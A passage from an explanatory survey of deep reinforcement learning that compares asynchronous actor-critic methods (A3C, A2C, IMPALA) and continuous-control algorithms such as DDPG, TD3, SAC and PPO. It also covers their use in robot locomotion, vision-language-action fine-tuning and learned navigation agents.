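| A3C | 4 days, CPU | 496.8 | 116.6 |
| A3C with LSTM | 4 days, CPU | 623.0 | 112.6 |

A3C set a new record for the mean score in half the training time and without a GPU, but prioritised DQN kept the higher median because A3C's scores were uneven across games. The LSTM version of A3C scored 23,846 in Space Invaders against 9,063 for prioritised DQN, but only 1,326 against 39,097 in Seaquest. It also scored almost nothing in Freeway and Enduro, which several DQN variants played well. The table compares training times rather than amounts of data, which favours A3C because it consumes data quickly.

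More threads made training faster. Averaged over seven games, A3C reached a fixed reference score 2.1 times as fast with two threads as with one, 3.7 times with four, 6.9 times with eight and 12.5 times with sixteen. One-step Q-learning was 24.1 times as fast with sixteen threads. That exceeds the increase in computing power, so it must also have needed less data, and Mnih and colleagues suggest that parallel threads reduce the bias of one-step targets. Shen and colleagues later proved that the data needed per worker can fall in proportion to the number of workers. Their proof of this speed-up assumes a linear critic and independently drawn samples, and neither assumption holds for a robot driving down a corridor with a neural network.

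Two other experiments were closer to robotics. In a 3D car-racing simulator, the agent received only the camera image and earned rewards for speed along the track. After about 12 hours, A3C reached roughly 75 to 90 per cent of a human tester's score in all four settings, which combined slow or fast cars with the presence or absence of opponents. It performed best of the four parallel methods. A3C also learned a range of simulated motor-control tasks.

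The other experiment used a maze called Labyrinth, with a new random layout in every 60-second episode. Apples were worth 1 point. A portal was worth 10 points, moved the agent to a random place and restored the apples, so the best plan was to find the portal and keep returning to it. An A3C agent with an LSTM learned from 84 by 84 pixel colour images to average about 50 points, equal to five trips through the portal. Mnih and colleagues gave no human score for comparison, so it is hard to tell how good 50 is. But the agent could not have memorised a route, which makes the result more relevant to navigation than any of the Atari scores.

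### Whether asynchrony itself helps

A3C combines parallel copies with asynchronous updates, and the 2016 experiments didn't test their effects separately. Some researchers wondered whether the asynchrony itself was useful because it added noise that encouraged exploration. A synchronous version, advantage actor-critic (A2C), can test this. In A2C, the program waits for every copy to finish its segment, averages their gradients, and updates the shared weights once.

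When OpenAI released its A2C code in 2017, it reported that A2C performed better than its own asynchronous implementations and that it had seen no evidence that the noise from asynchrony helped. A2C also ran more efficiently on a machine with one GPU, because GPUs work best on large batches. The announcement gave no scores for the comparison with A3C, so on its own it is fairly weak evidence.

Stooke and Abbeel ran A2C and A3C on the same eight-GPU machine and found little difference in speed. A2C took 0.59 hours for 50 million steps and A3C took 0.65. Neither method scored clearly higher over 49 games. A2C with 16 simulators had a median of 65 per cent and a mean of 250. With 128 simulators, its median fell to 48 while its mean rose to 800. An A3C version with three learners of 16 simulators each fell between these on both measures, at 53 and 540. The number of simulators seems to have mattered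 more than whether the updates were synchronous.

Asynchrony helps when some simulators are slower than others, because a synchronous program has to wait for the slowest. Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018), in *IMPALA*, measured this in two 3D tasks, one of which had episodes of varying length and slow restarts. Without a GPU, A2C that synchronised after every step handled 9,000 frames per second in the steadier task and 5,000 in the uneven one, while A3C handled 6,500 and 9,000. Synchronising less often can recover much of the speed lost to waiting. A2C that synchronised only at the end of each multi-step segment handled 16,000 and 17,500 frames per second, faster than A3C in both tasks.

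A2C has become the usual way to run the algorithm on one machine. The *A2C* page in the manual for Stable-Baselines3, a library of standard algorithms, describes it as the synchronous variant of A3C, which also uses multiple workers to avoid the need for a replay buffer.

### Old data and IMPALA's correction

Asynchronous updates are always slightly out of date. An A3C thread computes its gradient with the weights it copied at the start of the segment, then applies it to the shared weights, which other threads have since changed. If 16 threads run at equal speed, about 15 other updates will have slightly changed the policy by then.

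The problem grows when a GPU processes data in batches, because the policy can change while the data wait. GA3C, presented in *Reinforcement Learning through Asynchronous Advantage Actor-Critic on a GPU* (Babaeizadeh, 2016), queues observations and rewards from many simulators for the GPU to process this way. According to Espeholt and colleagues, the delay made GA3C's learning unstable, and adding a small constant to the action probabilities only partly fixed it.

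IMPALA, the system of Espeholt and colleagues, accepts the delay and corrects for it. Its actors don't compute gradients at all. They send their observations, actions and rewards to a central learner, along with the probability μ that their own, older policy gave each action. The learner compares μ with the probability π under its current policy. If π/μ is below 1, the current policy would take that action less often, so the learner gives the evidence less weight. The correction, V-trace, replaces the n-step return with

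vₜ = V(oₜ) + ρₜ[rₜ + γV(oₜ₊₁) − V(oₜ)] + γcₜ[vₜ₊₁ − V(oₜ₊₁)]

Both ρₜ and cₜ are the ratio π/μ, each capped so that a few large ratios don't dominate the update. With a finite cap on ρₜ, the critic learns the value of a policy between the old one and the current one. The cap on cₜ affects only the speed of learning. Espeholt and colleagues set both caps to 1.

In the earlier example of the three-step drive to the dock, the value estimates are 6, 7 and 8. If the actor chose the middle move with a probability of 0.5, but the learner's newer policy gives it only 0.25, the ratio for that step is 0.5. The ratios for the other steps are 1. The target for the last position is still 10. The target for the middle position falls from 9.89 to 8.45, halfway between the old estimate of 7 and the full return, and the target for the first falls from 9.78 to 8.35. If the two policies match, all the ratios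 are 1 and V-trace gives the ordinary n-step return.

The V-trace correction mattered even with short delays. Espeholt and colleagues trained IMPALA on five 3D tasks with and without it, averaging the three best settings for each. V-trace scored higher on all five. The gap was small in two tasks, such as a water maze (46.8 against 40.3), but much larger in others, such as laser tag (31.3 against 5.0) and a search for goal locations (229.2 against 94.9). When they filled half of every batch from a replay memory, which made the data older still, V-trace improved slightly on all five tasks and the uncorrected version got worse on all five.

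On a set of 30 3D tasks that included navigation, IMPALA took about 10 hours to match the performance A3C reached after 7.5 days. Its final score was 46.5 per cent of human level, compared with 23.8 per cent for A3C, with each task capped at 100 per cent. In separate tests on five single tasks, either IMPALA or A2C had the best final score on each. IMPALA beat A2C on two of the five, and Espeholt and colleagues suggest that more varied batches from asynchronous collection may be part of the reason. This hypothesis is the best argument that asynchrony improves learning, but V-trace could also explain the result.

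### Asynchronous training in 2025 and 2026

Few people now train the original A3C, but its division of labour is used again on a much larger scale, mostly in language models. A language model's actions are tokens, the word fragments it generates one at a time. Some answers are many times longer than others, so a synchronous system leaves expensive processors idle until the longest answer is finished. *PEARL* (2026) reports that industrial developers increasingly train asynchronously, and *GLM-5* (2026) describes a fully asynchronous system for training a large open model on coding and search.

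*AReaL* (Fu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses each answer once, as A3C does. It cut the training time of a small model from 41.0 hours to 14.8 with practically the same score on a mathematics contest (42.2 against 42.0 per cent). That run used a correction for old data, and without it, training on answers up to four updates old lowered the score to 23.3. With the correction, the score was still 41.0 when answers were up to eight updates old, but it fell to 36.9 with no age limit. The individual scores are noisy, since the uncorrected score was higher at eight updates than at four, but the corrected version scored higher than the uncorrected one at every age tested.

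The safe amount of delay depends on how fast the policy changes. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, studied GRPO, a method without a critic that compares each answer with the average of a group of answers to the same question. With no correction for old data, each doubling of the number of updates between weight copies roughly halved the largest stable learning rate. A lower rate sometimes only postponed the collapse, so a run that is still improving may not be stable.

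Developers disagree about whether the critic is worth training. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Hou, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the critic and trains it twice for every policy update. The method also ignores any token whose probability has changed too much since the model wrote it, and it helped train GLM-5.2, a model with 750 billion weights. On a 2025 mathematics contest, a smaller model scored 97.3 per cent with the full method, 93.5 with GRPO plus the same filter, and 84.2 with ordinary GRPO, which collapsed after about 160 steps. Most of the improvement therefore came from filtering old data, and a smaller part came from the critic and the other changes. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) has no critic. Using data about eight updates old, it scored 6.8 points higher than GRPO did using data about one update old, with the same number of attempts.

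In robotics, the main users of asynchronous actor-critic methods are developers of vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. *RL-VLA³* (2026) runs simulation, action selection and training asynchronously. In *AcceRL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain that this suits robots because the time for each simulation step depends on which objects are in contact, and episodes end at different times, so in a synchronous system every processor waits for the slowest. Their asynchronous system handled 2.4 times as much data as leading synchronous ones. To deal with old data, it recomputes the value estimates with the current critic and gives less weight to actions whose probability has changed a lot in either direction.

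A single physical robot can't act in several places at once, so asynchrony there means only that the robot keeps moving while the network trains. *Stable and Efficient Real-World Online VLA Post-Training via Asynchronous Replay-Anchored Policy Improvement* (2026) describes such a system. The learner makes 20 critic updates and 5 actor updates, sends the new policy to the robot, and starts again. It draws its training data from a replay memory, which A3C did not use.

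## Adapting the two methods to motors and continuous control

A robot that controls its motors directly has to choose torques or speeds from a continuous range. A3C needs only a different output layer for this, but DQN needs bigger changes because it picks its actions from a list. Researchers have tried dividing the range into a few settings, training a second network to find the best action, giving the value function a shape whose peak is easy to calculate, and sampling possible actions to find the best one.

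### Cutting the range into settings

The simplest approach is to give each motor a few fixed settings and leave DQN unchanged. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) counted the possible actions for an arm with seven joints. With only three settings per joint (a fixed torque one way, the same torque the other way, or none), there are 3⁷, or 2,187, combinations. Delicate work needs more settings per joint, and therefore many more combinations. The robot also has to learn about each torque largely separately, even though neighbouring torques have nearly the same effect.

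DQN is easier to adapt to wheeled robots. A robot with two wheels and five speeds per wheel has 25 possible actions, not many more than the 18 joystick actions DQN handled in Atari games.

### Training an actor to find the maximum

Lillicrap and colleagues replaced the search for the best action with a second network. Their method, deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), has a critic that takes in an observation and an action and outputs the action value Q(o, a). It also has an actor that takes in an observation and outputs a single action, μ(o). The critic learns as in DQN, except that the actor's choice stands in for the maximum:

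y = r + γ Q(o′, μ(o′; φ⁻); θ⁻)

Here φ⁻ and θ⁻ are the weights of slowly changing copies of the actor and the critic. The actor learns from the slope of Q with respect to the action. If a slightly higher torque would raise Q, the update changes the weights so that the actor outputs a slightly higher torque.

Suppose the corridor robot can set its forward speed anywhere from 0 to 1 metre per second. As it approaches a bend, the critic's value for speed a is 9 − 2(a − 0.6)², which peaks at 0.6. If the actor outputs 0.4, the slope is +0.8, so the update raises the speed. At 0.6 the slope is zero and the actor stops changing. Following the slope lets the program reach this speed without comparing one speed with another.

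DDPG keeps DQN's replay memory but updates its target networks slightly at every step instead of copying the weights at intervals: θ⁻ ← τθ + (1 − τ)θ⁻. With τ at 0.005, a common later setting, the influence of the old weights halves after about 138 updates. DDPG explores by adding random noise to the actor's output, which it can do freely because it is off-policy.

Using the same settings for every task, DDPG learned more than 20 simulated tasks, including balancing, grasping and walking. On some of them, it outscored a planner that had full access to the simulator's physics. But in a car-racing game, some runs learned to complete a lap while others with the same settings failed to learn a sensible way to drive.

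This unreliability arises partly because the actor moves towards actions whose value the critic overestimates. In *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018) compared DDPG's predicted returns with its policy's actual returns and found clear overestimation. Double DQN's remedy hardly helped because the actor changes so slowly that the current and target networks give nearly the same estimates, so one can't correct the other.

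Their alternative, twin delayed DDPG (TD3), trains two critics from different starting weights and uses the lower estimate:

y = r + γ min(Q₁, Q₂)(o′, μ(o′) + noise)

If the critics give 5.6 and 4.9 for the next action, the target uses 4.9. This can make values too low, but a low estimate does less damage than a high one because it steers the actor's updates away from that action rather than toward it. The small random noise in the target keeps the actor from settling on a narrow, probably false peak in the value estimates. TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates, so the critics' estimates can improve before the actor changes.

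Fujimoto and colleagues trained each method for a million steps and repeated every TD3 run ten times. PPO, in the last column, is an on-policy method described below.

| Simulated robot | DDPG | DDPG, retuned | TD3 | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,306 | 8,577 | 9,637 | 1,795 |
| Hopper | 2,020 | 1,860 | 3,564 | 2,165 |
| Walker2d | 1,844 | 3,098 | 4,683 | 3,318 |
| Ant | 1,005 | 889 | 4,372 | 1,083 |

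Better settings explain most of the gain on HalfCheetah, but none of it on Ant, a four-legged robot. In a separate comparison, removing the rule that takes the lower of the two estimates cut the Ant score from 4,185 to 850 and slightly raised the HalfCheetah score. The million-step limit favours methods that reuse their data, so PPO can perform better with a fast simulator than the table shows.

Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses two critics and a replay memory, but its actor outputs a range of possible actions. Its target adds a bonus for unpredictability:

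y = r + γ [min(Q₁, Q₂)(o′, a′) − α log π(a′ | o′)]

The program draws a′ from the current policy, and α sets the size of the entropy bonus. A3C rewards entropy only at the current step, whereas SAC includes future entropy in the action values, so the robot learns to favour positions from which several different actions would work.

SAC made it practical for robots to learn to walk on real hardware. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018), a small four-legged robot called Minitaur learned to walk in about two hours, or 160,000 steps, without simulation. It then coped with terrain and obstacles it had not met in training. *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) points out that this speed matters because falls quickly damage the robot. It also reports that hardware delays and missing sensor information made learning significantly worse, which is another case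 of the robot observing only part of its state.

### A value function with one peak

Normalised advantage functions (NAF), introduced in *Continuous Deep Q-Learning with Model-based Acceleration* (2016), do without a separately trained actor. Like the dueling network, a NAF network splits Q into a state value and an advantage, but it forces the advantage to be a quadratic curve:

Q(o, a) = V(o) − ½ (a − μ(o))ᵀ P(o) (a − μ(o))

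The network outputs V, μ and a matrix P, which sets how steeply the value falls away from the peak. The best action is always μ, and its value is V, so the target is r + γV(o′). The speed curve in the DDPG example has this form, with V = 9, μ = 0.6 and P = 4.

Gu, Holly and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation with Asynchronous Off-Policy Updates*, used NAF to teach real robot arms to pull open a door. Each arm ran its own copy of the policy 20 times a second and sent its experience to a shared replay memory. A central computer trained the network about 100 times a second, and the arms fetched new weights at the start of each attempt. A3C's threads could discard their data because simulated steps cost little. Here the arms were the bottleneck, so Gu and colleagues kept everything. (Researchers later trained a laser-guided navigation robot with an asynchronous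 version of DDPG.)

Two arms learned to open the door in about 2.5 hours, while one arm needed well over four. The final policy succeeded in 20 out of 20 trials, though its true success rate could be as low as about 86 per cent. The task was easier than it sounds because the door stayed in the same place, a sensor measured how far it had opened, and the reward rose as the gripper approached the handle. For safety, the program capped the speed of each joint and kept the hand inside an imaginary sphere.

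NAF can represent only one peak in the value function, which is a real restriction. If a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right, the true value has a peak for each side, with a collision between them. NAF may put its single peak in the middle, which would steer the robot into the pillar.

### Searching by sampling

Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, met this problem in grasping, where reaching for either of two objects is good and reaching for the gap between them is useless. They also wanted to avoid the instability of training an actor, so they kept only a Q-network and searched it at every step with the cross-entropy method:

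1. The program draws 64 random actions and gets the network's value for each.
2. It fits a bell curve to the best six.
3. It draws 64 more actions from that curve and uses the result to choose the action.

The same search finds the maximum in the training target. Seven robot arms made 580,000 grasp attempts over four months, about 800 robot-hours. A scripted policy that succeeded 15 to 30 per cent of the time controlled the first attempts, because random movements would almost never have picked anything up.

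Trained on this stored data alone, the policy grasped unfamiliar objects in 87 per cent of attempts. Another 28,000 attempts, made with the latest policy during training, raised this to 96 per cent. An earlier method that learned to predict only whether the next grasp would succeed reached 78 per cent with 900,000 attempts of its own. Kalashnikov and colleagues suggest that the fresh data helped so much because it exposed actions the network had overvalued. Stored data can't correct such an error if it doesn't include the action.

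The policy also learned to separate objects before grasping them and to try again when one slipped. However, each decision takes 128 evaluations of the network, and 64 random samples cover very little of the range of possible actions when a robot has many joints.

### A policy with a mean and a spread

An actor-critic policy that outputs a bell curve for each motor needs only a mean and a spread per joint, or 14 numbers for the seven-joint arm instead of 2,187. Mnih and colleagues tested A3C this way on simulated robots in 2016, and it found good solutions to every task in under 24 hours.

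The update is the same policy gradient as before. If the mean speed is 0.4 with a spread of 0.1, and the robot draws 0.5 and does better than expected, the mean moves towards 0.5. If the robot does worse, the mean moves away from 0.5. The size of the step is hard to choose. Too small a step wastes data, but too large a step can ruin the policy that collects the next batch.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, limits the step. Parallel copies of the robot collect a batch, and the program trains on it for several passes before discarding it. For each action, it computes the ratio ρ between the action's probability under the new policy and under the policy that collected the data. It then maximises the average of

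min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A)

where A is the advantage and ε is usually 0.2, so the clip holds ρ between 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows four cases:

| Ratio ρ | Advantage A | ρA | Clipped ρA | Objective | Effect on this action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | +2 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | None |
| 1.4 | −2 | −2.8 | −2.4 | −2.8 | Becomes less likely |
| 0.7 | +2 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.4 | Becomes more likely |
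| 0.7 | −2 | −1.4 | −1.6 | −1.6 | None |

Once a good action has become 20 per cent more likely, raising its probability further does not increase the objective. If an update has moved the policy in the wrong direction, the full gradient remains to correct it. In the speed example, moving the mean from 0.40 to 0.42 already makes a speed of 0.5 about 1.2 times as likely, so at that point the action stops contributing to the gradient that moves the mean.

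Schulman and colleagues tested PPO's clipping on seven simulated robots, scoring the initial random policy as 0 and the best result as 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with the clipping parameter ε at 0.2, 0.76 with ε at 0.1, and 0.70 with ε at 0.3. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, largely because one robot ended up far worse than random.

Clipping lets PPO reuse a batch for only a few passes. If the means for seven joints all moved as far as in the speed example, the ratios would multiply to about 3.5. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *FlashSAC* that with many motors these ratios vary too much to correct for old data, so PPO has to keep collecting new data.

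### Choosing a method

| Method | Main strength | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| DQN with fixed settings | Simple, and can represent several separate good actions | The list explodes as joints are added |
| DDPG | Reuses data and acts quickly | The actor follows the critic's errors, and identical runs end differently |
| TD3 | Much less overestimation | Values can be too low, and exploration depends on added noise |
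| SAC | Learns how much to explore | Can become unstable with many motors |
| NAF | Calculates the best action directly | Misses all but one good option |
| QT-Opt | Handles several good options without an actor | Slow decisions, and a poor search with many motors |
| PPO | Stable and easy to run in parallel | Needs a great deal of fresh data |

The choice between SAC and PPO usually depends most on how slow or risky each trial is. If the robot has to learn on hardware, where falls and collisions can damage it, an off-policy method such as SAC helps because it can train on each step many times. With a fast simulator, PPO's need for more data matters less, and its training is more predictable. Simulators that render camera images or model complicated contacts are slower, which makes reusing data more valuable again.

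Kim and colleagues' experiments fit this pattern. On 15 tasks with relatively few motors and a fast simulator, PPO nearly matched FlashSAC, their improved version of SAC. On 40 tasks where only one simulated robot ran at a time, PPO did particularly badly.

### Thousands of simulated robots

Most robot policies now train in simulators that run thousands of copies of the robot on a graphics processor. PPO became the standard method for this. *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes* (Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) notes that widely used robot-learning software often supports only PPO. *QTOP* (2026) still describes it as the most common choice. *FlashRFCL* (2026) calls off-policy methods rare in massively parallel control, even though recent ones can match or beat PPO's final performance in less time.

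In *FastTD3*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) made only a few changes to TD3. They ran many simulators at once, trained on batches of 32,768 transitions, and had the critic predict a distribution of returns instead of an average. FastTD3 solved a range of humanoid tasks in under three hours on one graphics processor, while earlier algorithms had failed many tasks from the same benchmark after 48 hours. Its policy also walked on a real full-size humanoid, which they believe was a first for an off-policy method.

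The same experiments show a weakness in such comparisons, because a higher return in simulation doesn't guarantee a better walk. With a reward that engineers had tuned for PPO, FastTD3 learned a gait whose abrupt arm movements made it unusable on a real robot. Stronger penalties fixed this, but PPO trained with those penalties produced a gait that was too slow.

By the end of 2025, improved versions of FastTD3 and its SAC counterpart, FastSAC, could train a humanoid to walk in 15 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Training included rough ground, random pushes and domain randomisation, which varies physical properties such as friction and mass. PPO struggled when the pushes came every one to three seconds.

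FlashSAC used 1,024 simulators to train a policy that ran on a real humanoid. The robot could walk on flat ground after about 20 minutes of training, compared with three hours for PPO, and climb stairs after four hours, compared with nearly 20 hours for PPO. Both methods used the same reward, so the differences could partly reflect which method that reward suited better.

Researchers have not settled on the best training setup. Kim and colleagues got the best results from large networks and few updates, while Seo and colleagues found that more updates per simulation step usually sped up training. Seo and colleagues also found that using the lower of the two critics' estimates was generally better until they added layer normalisation, after which averaging the two worked better. *FastDSAC* (2026) warns that large batches and frequent updates can still make value learning less stable.

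Drone racing tests the same kind of learned control at high speed. *MonoRace* (2026) reports that in 2022 a system called Swift became the first to beat champion-level pilots in head-to-head races, and describes controllers trained with deep reinforcement learning as the state of the art. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned policy's best lap took 5.10 seconds, narrowly beating the 5.19 seconds of one champion-level pilot. In *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), drones learned fast flight and racing tactics when rewarded only for finishing a lap before their opponent.

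### Fine-tuning vision-language-action models

A vision-language-action model usually starts by imitating human demonstrations, so it can attempt many tasks before any reinforcement learning. Dong, Hung and colleagues (2026) argue in *EXPO-FT* that such models consistently fall short of the reliability needed for real use. Reinforcement learning then improves a policy that already works some of the time, which avoids the long early stage when a robot earns no reward.

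PPO's objective can be used directly. *RobustVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for completing the task and 0 otherwise, and uses no critic. The model makes several attempts from the same starting point, and each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the others. If one attempt in four succeeds, its advantage is 1 and each failure's is −0.33. If all four succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

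Running many attempts on a real robot takes time, so some developers leave most of the large model unchanged. In *RL Token*, Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026) compress the model's internal features into a short summary and train a small actor and critic on it. After minutes to a few hours of practice, their robots became up to three times as fast at the hardest part of four tasks, including inserting an Ethernet plug and fastening a zip tie. Success rates also rose significantly.

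Q-learning can also be used for continuous control. Q-Transformer, a 2023 system that Zhang and colleagues list among earlier approaches, chooses one part of a movement at a time, based partly on the parts already chosen. This makes fixed settings practical again. An arm with seven joints and three settings per joint needs 21 values instead of one for each of the 2,187 combinations.

### What is left of DQN and A3C

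Few builders would now use either original algorithm to control motors. TD3 and SAC keep DQN's replay memory, its slowly changing target network, and its targets that add a reward to a discounted estimate. They drop the list of action values and the epsilon-greedy exploration. PPO keeps A3C's parallel copies, critic and multi-step advantages, but it normally synchronizes the copies and trains on each batch several times. FastTD3 and FlashSAC combine the two approaches by filling a DQN-style memory with data from many parallel simulators. A robot that only has to pick one of a few moves, like the original corridor robot, can still use DQN almost unchanged.

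## Building an agent that navigates

The corridor robot had to find one dock in one building. A more useful robot would go wherever somebody sent it, including through buildings it had never been in. Besides choosing a learning algorithm, the builders of such a robot have to decide what it observes, how they give it a goal, how it remembers where it has been, and what earns it a reward.

### Steering by laser distances

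In *Virtual-to-real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tai, Paolo and Liu (2017) trained a wheeled robot to navigate using only 14 numbers as input: ten laser distances across the 180 degrees ahead, the distance and angle to the target, and the robot's last forward and turning speeds. Three fully connected layers turned these into a forward speed of up to 0.5 metres per second and a turning speed of up to 57 degrees per second. The robot could not reverse because the laser readings didn't cover the space behind it.

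The laser-guided robot learned with an asynchronous version of DDPG. One thread drives the robot and stores its experience while another trains the networks, so the robot doesn't wait for each update. Training took 800,000 steps, or about 20 hours, in a simulated room ten metres square.

Tai and colleagues then ran the policy on a real robot in an office, with no further training, and it reached every target in a fixed sequence without a collision. They gave the same ten distances to Move Base, a standard map-based planner, which got stuck in narrow passages and needed human help. This put Move Base at a disadvantage, because it normally uses the full laser scan. The learned policy also took a more winding path, which Tai and colleagues attributed partly to its lack of memory. The policy did not use a map, but a separate program, amcl, worked out the robot's position by matching laser readings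 to one.

The layout of the training room made a large difference. A policy trained among widely spaced obstacles failed in early tests on the real robot. The successful policy had trained in a room with obstacles packed closely around the starting point.

Plain DQN can do a similar job if the robot chooses from a short list of turns, as de Moraes, Kich and colleagues (2023) showed in *Double Deep Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Low Dimensional Sensing Mapless Navigation*. Their simulated robot always drives forward at 0.15 metres per second and picks one of five turning speeds, so the network needs only five outputs. Its input is 24 laser distances plus the distance and angle to the target. DQN and Double DQN both reached the target in all 100 trials in an empty room and all 100 in a room with four pillars. In a harder room with blocks in the middle, Double DQN succeeded 97 times and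 DQN 89. Less overestimation could explain the difference, but so could luck in training, since the results don't show how much success varied between training runs. The trials also used only four fixed targets, and none involved a real robot.

Laser distances transfer well from simulation because a wall two metres away gives nearly the same reading in simulation and in reality, whatever its colour or lighting. But ten beams spread evenly over 180 degrees are 20 degrees apart, which leaves gaps of about 70 centimetres at a distance of two metres, easily wide enough to miss a chair leg. A few distances also cannot distinguish a fridge from a cupboard. A camera image can, but the network then has to extract the relevant information from tens of thousands of numbers, and simulated images differ from real ones in texture and lighting as well as shape.

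### Giving the agent a goal

*On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang et al., 2018) distinguishes three kinds of goal: a point, such as five metres north and ten east; an object, such as a fridge; and an area, such as a kitchen. The laser robots had point goals. Finding an object or an area also requires some knowledge of what fridges and kitchens look like and where they are usually found. A user can specify a goal with coordinates, a category name, a photograph or a description in words.

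A standard DQN or A3C agent has no input for the goal. The goal is implicit in the rewards used in training, so a new goal requires training a new network. The target-driven agent of Zhu and colleagues, the source of the corridor robot's numbers, takes a picture of the goal as a second input. A single policy can then serve many goals, and what it learns while reaching one goal can help it reach others.

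The network handles the two pictures in matching branches:

1. ResNet-50, a network that other researchers had already trained to recognise objects in photographs, turns each image into 2,048 numbers. Its weights stay frozen. The observation branch uses the last four frames.
2. A further layer reduces each branch to 512 numbers. Both branches use the same weights for this, so the network describes the current view and the target in the same terms and can compare them.
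3. The next layer merges the two descriptions into one set of 512 numbers.
4. Two more layers, which are different for each room, produce the probabilities of the four actions and a state value.

Training followed A3C, with 100 threads that each had a different target. Every thread updated the shared layers, but only threads in a given room updated that room's layers. A million frames took about 1.25 hours, so the full 100 million took about five days.

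The test used 100 targets in 20 simulated rooms. An episode ended at the target or after 10,000 steps.

| Method | Average steps to the target |
|---|---|
| Random moves | 2,744.3 |
| One-step Q-learning | 2,539.2 |
| A3C, one thread per target | 1,241.3 |
| A3C, four threads per target | 723.5 |
| Target-driven, no room-specific layers | 581.6 |
| Target-driven, full model | 210.7 |
| Shortest path | 17.6 |

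One-step Q-learning barely beat random moves, while the full model needed less than a third of the steps of the better A3C agent. The full model's average was still 12 times the shortest path. This average is hard to interpret because an agent that took the shortest path in 98 per cent of episodes and got lost for all 10,000 steps in the other 2 per cent would average 217 steps, and so would one that wandered a little in every episode.

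Zhu and colleagues found that the agent either reached targets it had not trained on quickly or failed completely, so they switched to measuring how often it arrived within 500 steps. In rooms where it had trained, this success rate rose with the number of training targets and fell as the new target got farther from the nearest training target. The agent needed new room-specific layers and further training for a new room, but this training went faster when the shared layers had been trained on more rooms. The version without room-specific layers could be used in a new room without further training, but it did worse there than random moves.

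In a small real-robot trial, Zhu and colleagues photographed one room from 28 positions, facing four ways at each, and trained the robot to reach a door and a microwave. Fine-tuning all the trainable layers of the policy learned in simulation was 44 per cent faster than training from scratch. The robot coped with random starting points and some changes to the lighting and furniture, but Zhu and colleagues reported no success rate. The trial is evidence that simulation can shorten training, but it does not show that the robot could find its way around an unfamiliar building, because the robot had trained in the room where it was tested.

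### Remembering the route

Frame stacking gave the target-driven agent a memory of four images. In *Vision-based Navigation Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kulhánek, Derner and colleagues (2019) compared this with an LSTM, the recurrent network that some A3C agents used. They trained two otherwise similar agents in only one simulated 3D game, and the one with the LSTM earned clearly more reward. They explain that stacking more than four frames makes the network and its memory use too large.

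Kulhánek and colleagues' complete agent, an A2C agent with an LSTM, also learned much faster than the target-driven agent. In four simulated rooms, it found the best routes after about half a million frames, while the target-driven agent had not settled on a good policy after seven million. Their agent also used different image-processing layers and training signals, so the faster learning can't be attributed to the LSTM alone.

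How much memory helps depends on the task. Mirowski, Pascanu and colleagues trained A3C agents in five simulated mazes with fixed walls (*Learning to Navigate in Complex Environments*, 2016). The rewards were similar to Labyrinth's. Agents earned 1 or 2 points for fruit and 10 for reaching the goal, then had to find the goal again from a random place. In two mazes, the goal stayed in the same place across episodes. In the other three, it moved between episodes but not during one, so a good agent would explore until it first found the goal in each episode, then remember where it was.

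Their full navigator has two stacked LSTMs. The first receives the last reward and features of the camera image, which may help it associate places with rewards. The second also receives the agent's velocity and last action, and produces the policy. The table shows average scores for the best five of 64 training runs, with each score as a percentage of an expert human's in brackets.

| Maze | No memory | One LSTM | Full navigator |
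|---|---|---|---|
| Small, fixed goal | 79 (83%) | 98 (103%) | 119 (125%) |
| Large, fixed goal | 81 (47%) | 153 (91%) | 200 (116%) |
| Small, moving goal | 61 (58%) | 65 (61%) | 96 (91%) |
| Large, moving goal | 69 (40%) | 57 (33%) | 103 (59%) |
| I-shaped, moving goal | 98 | 244 | 268 |

The agent without memory did surprisingly well in the small maze with a fixed goal, and its best version reached the goal in all 100 test episodes. Mirowski and colleagues suggest that it either stored the right response to each view in its weights or learned to follow walls. They also trained a simple classifier to work out the agent's position from the network's internal activity, and 64 per cent of the time it picked the correct square out of 50. Many views in that maze evidently identify a place on their own, unlike the two blank end walls in the corridor robot's office. A high score in a fixed maze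 is therefore weak evidence that an agent can navigate, and the full navigator later did badly on maps it had not trained on.

Memory made the clearest difference in the I-shaped maze, where the goal is in one of four alcoves. The best agent without memory took 9.3 seconds to find the goal the first time and 9.0 seconds on later trips, so finding it once barely helped. An agent with one LSTM took 15.3 seconds the first time but only 3.2 seconds on later trips. In the other two mazes with moving goals, an agent with one LSTM did little or no better than one without memory, and most of the improvement came from the navigator's other additions.

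### Extra predictions

One of those additions was a second task, predicting depth. A maze agent may go hundreds of steps without a reward, so the reward alone gives the network little to learn from. Depth, the distance to whatever is visible at each point in the current view, is available at every step because the simulator has to calculate it anyway. Mirowski and colleagues had the network predict a coarse 4-by-16 depth map from the colour image, assigning each point to one of eight distance bands. The program adds the gradient of this prediction error to the A3C gradient. To predict depth, the shared layers have to represent walls and openings, which the policy can then use. Predicting depth worked better than supplying it as an input, and it lets the trained agent run with only an ordinary camera.

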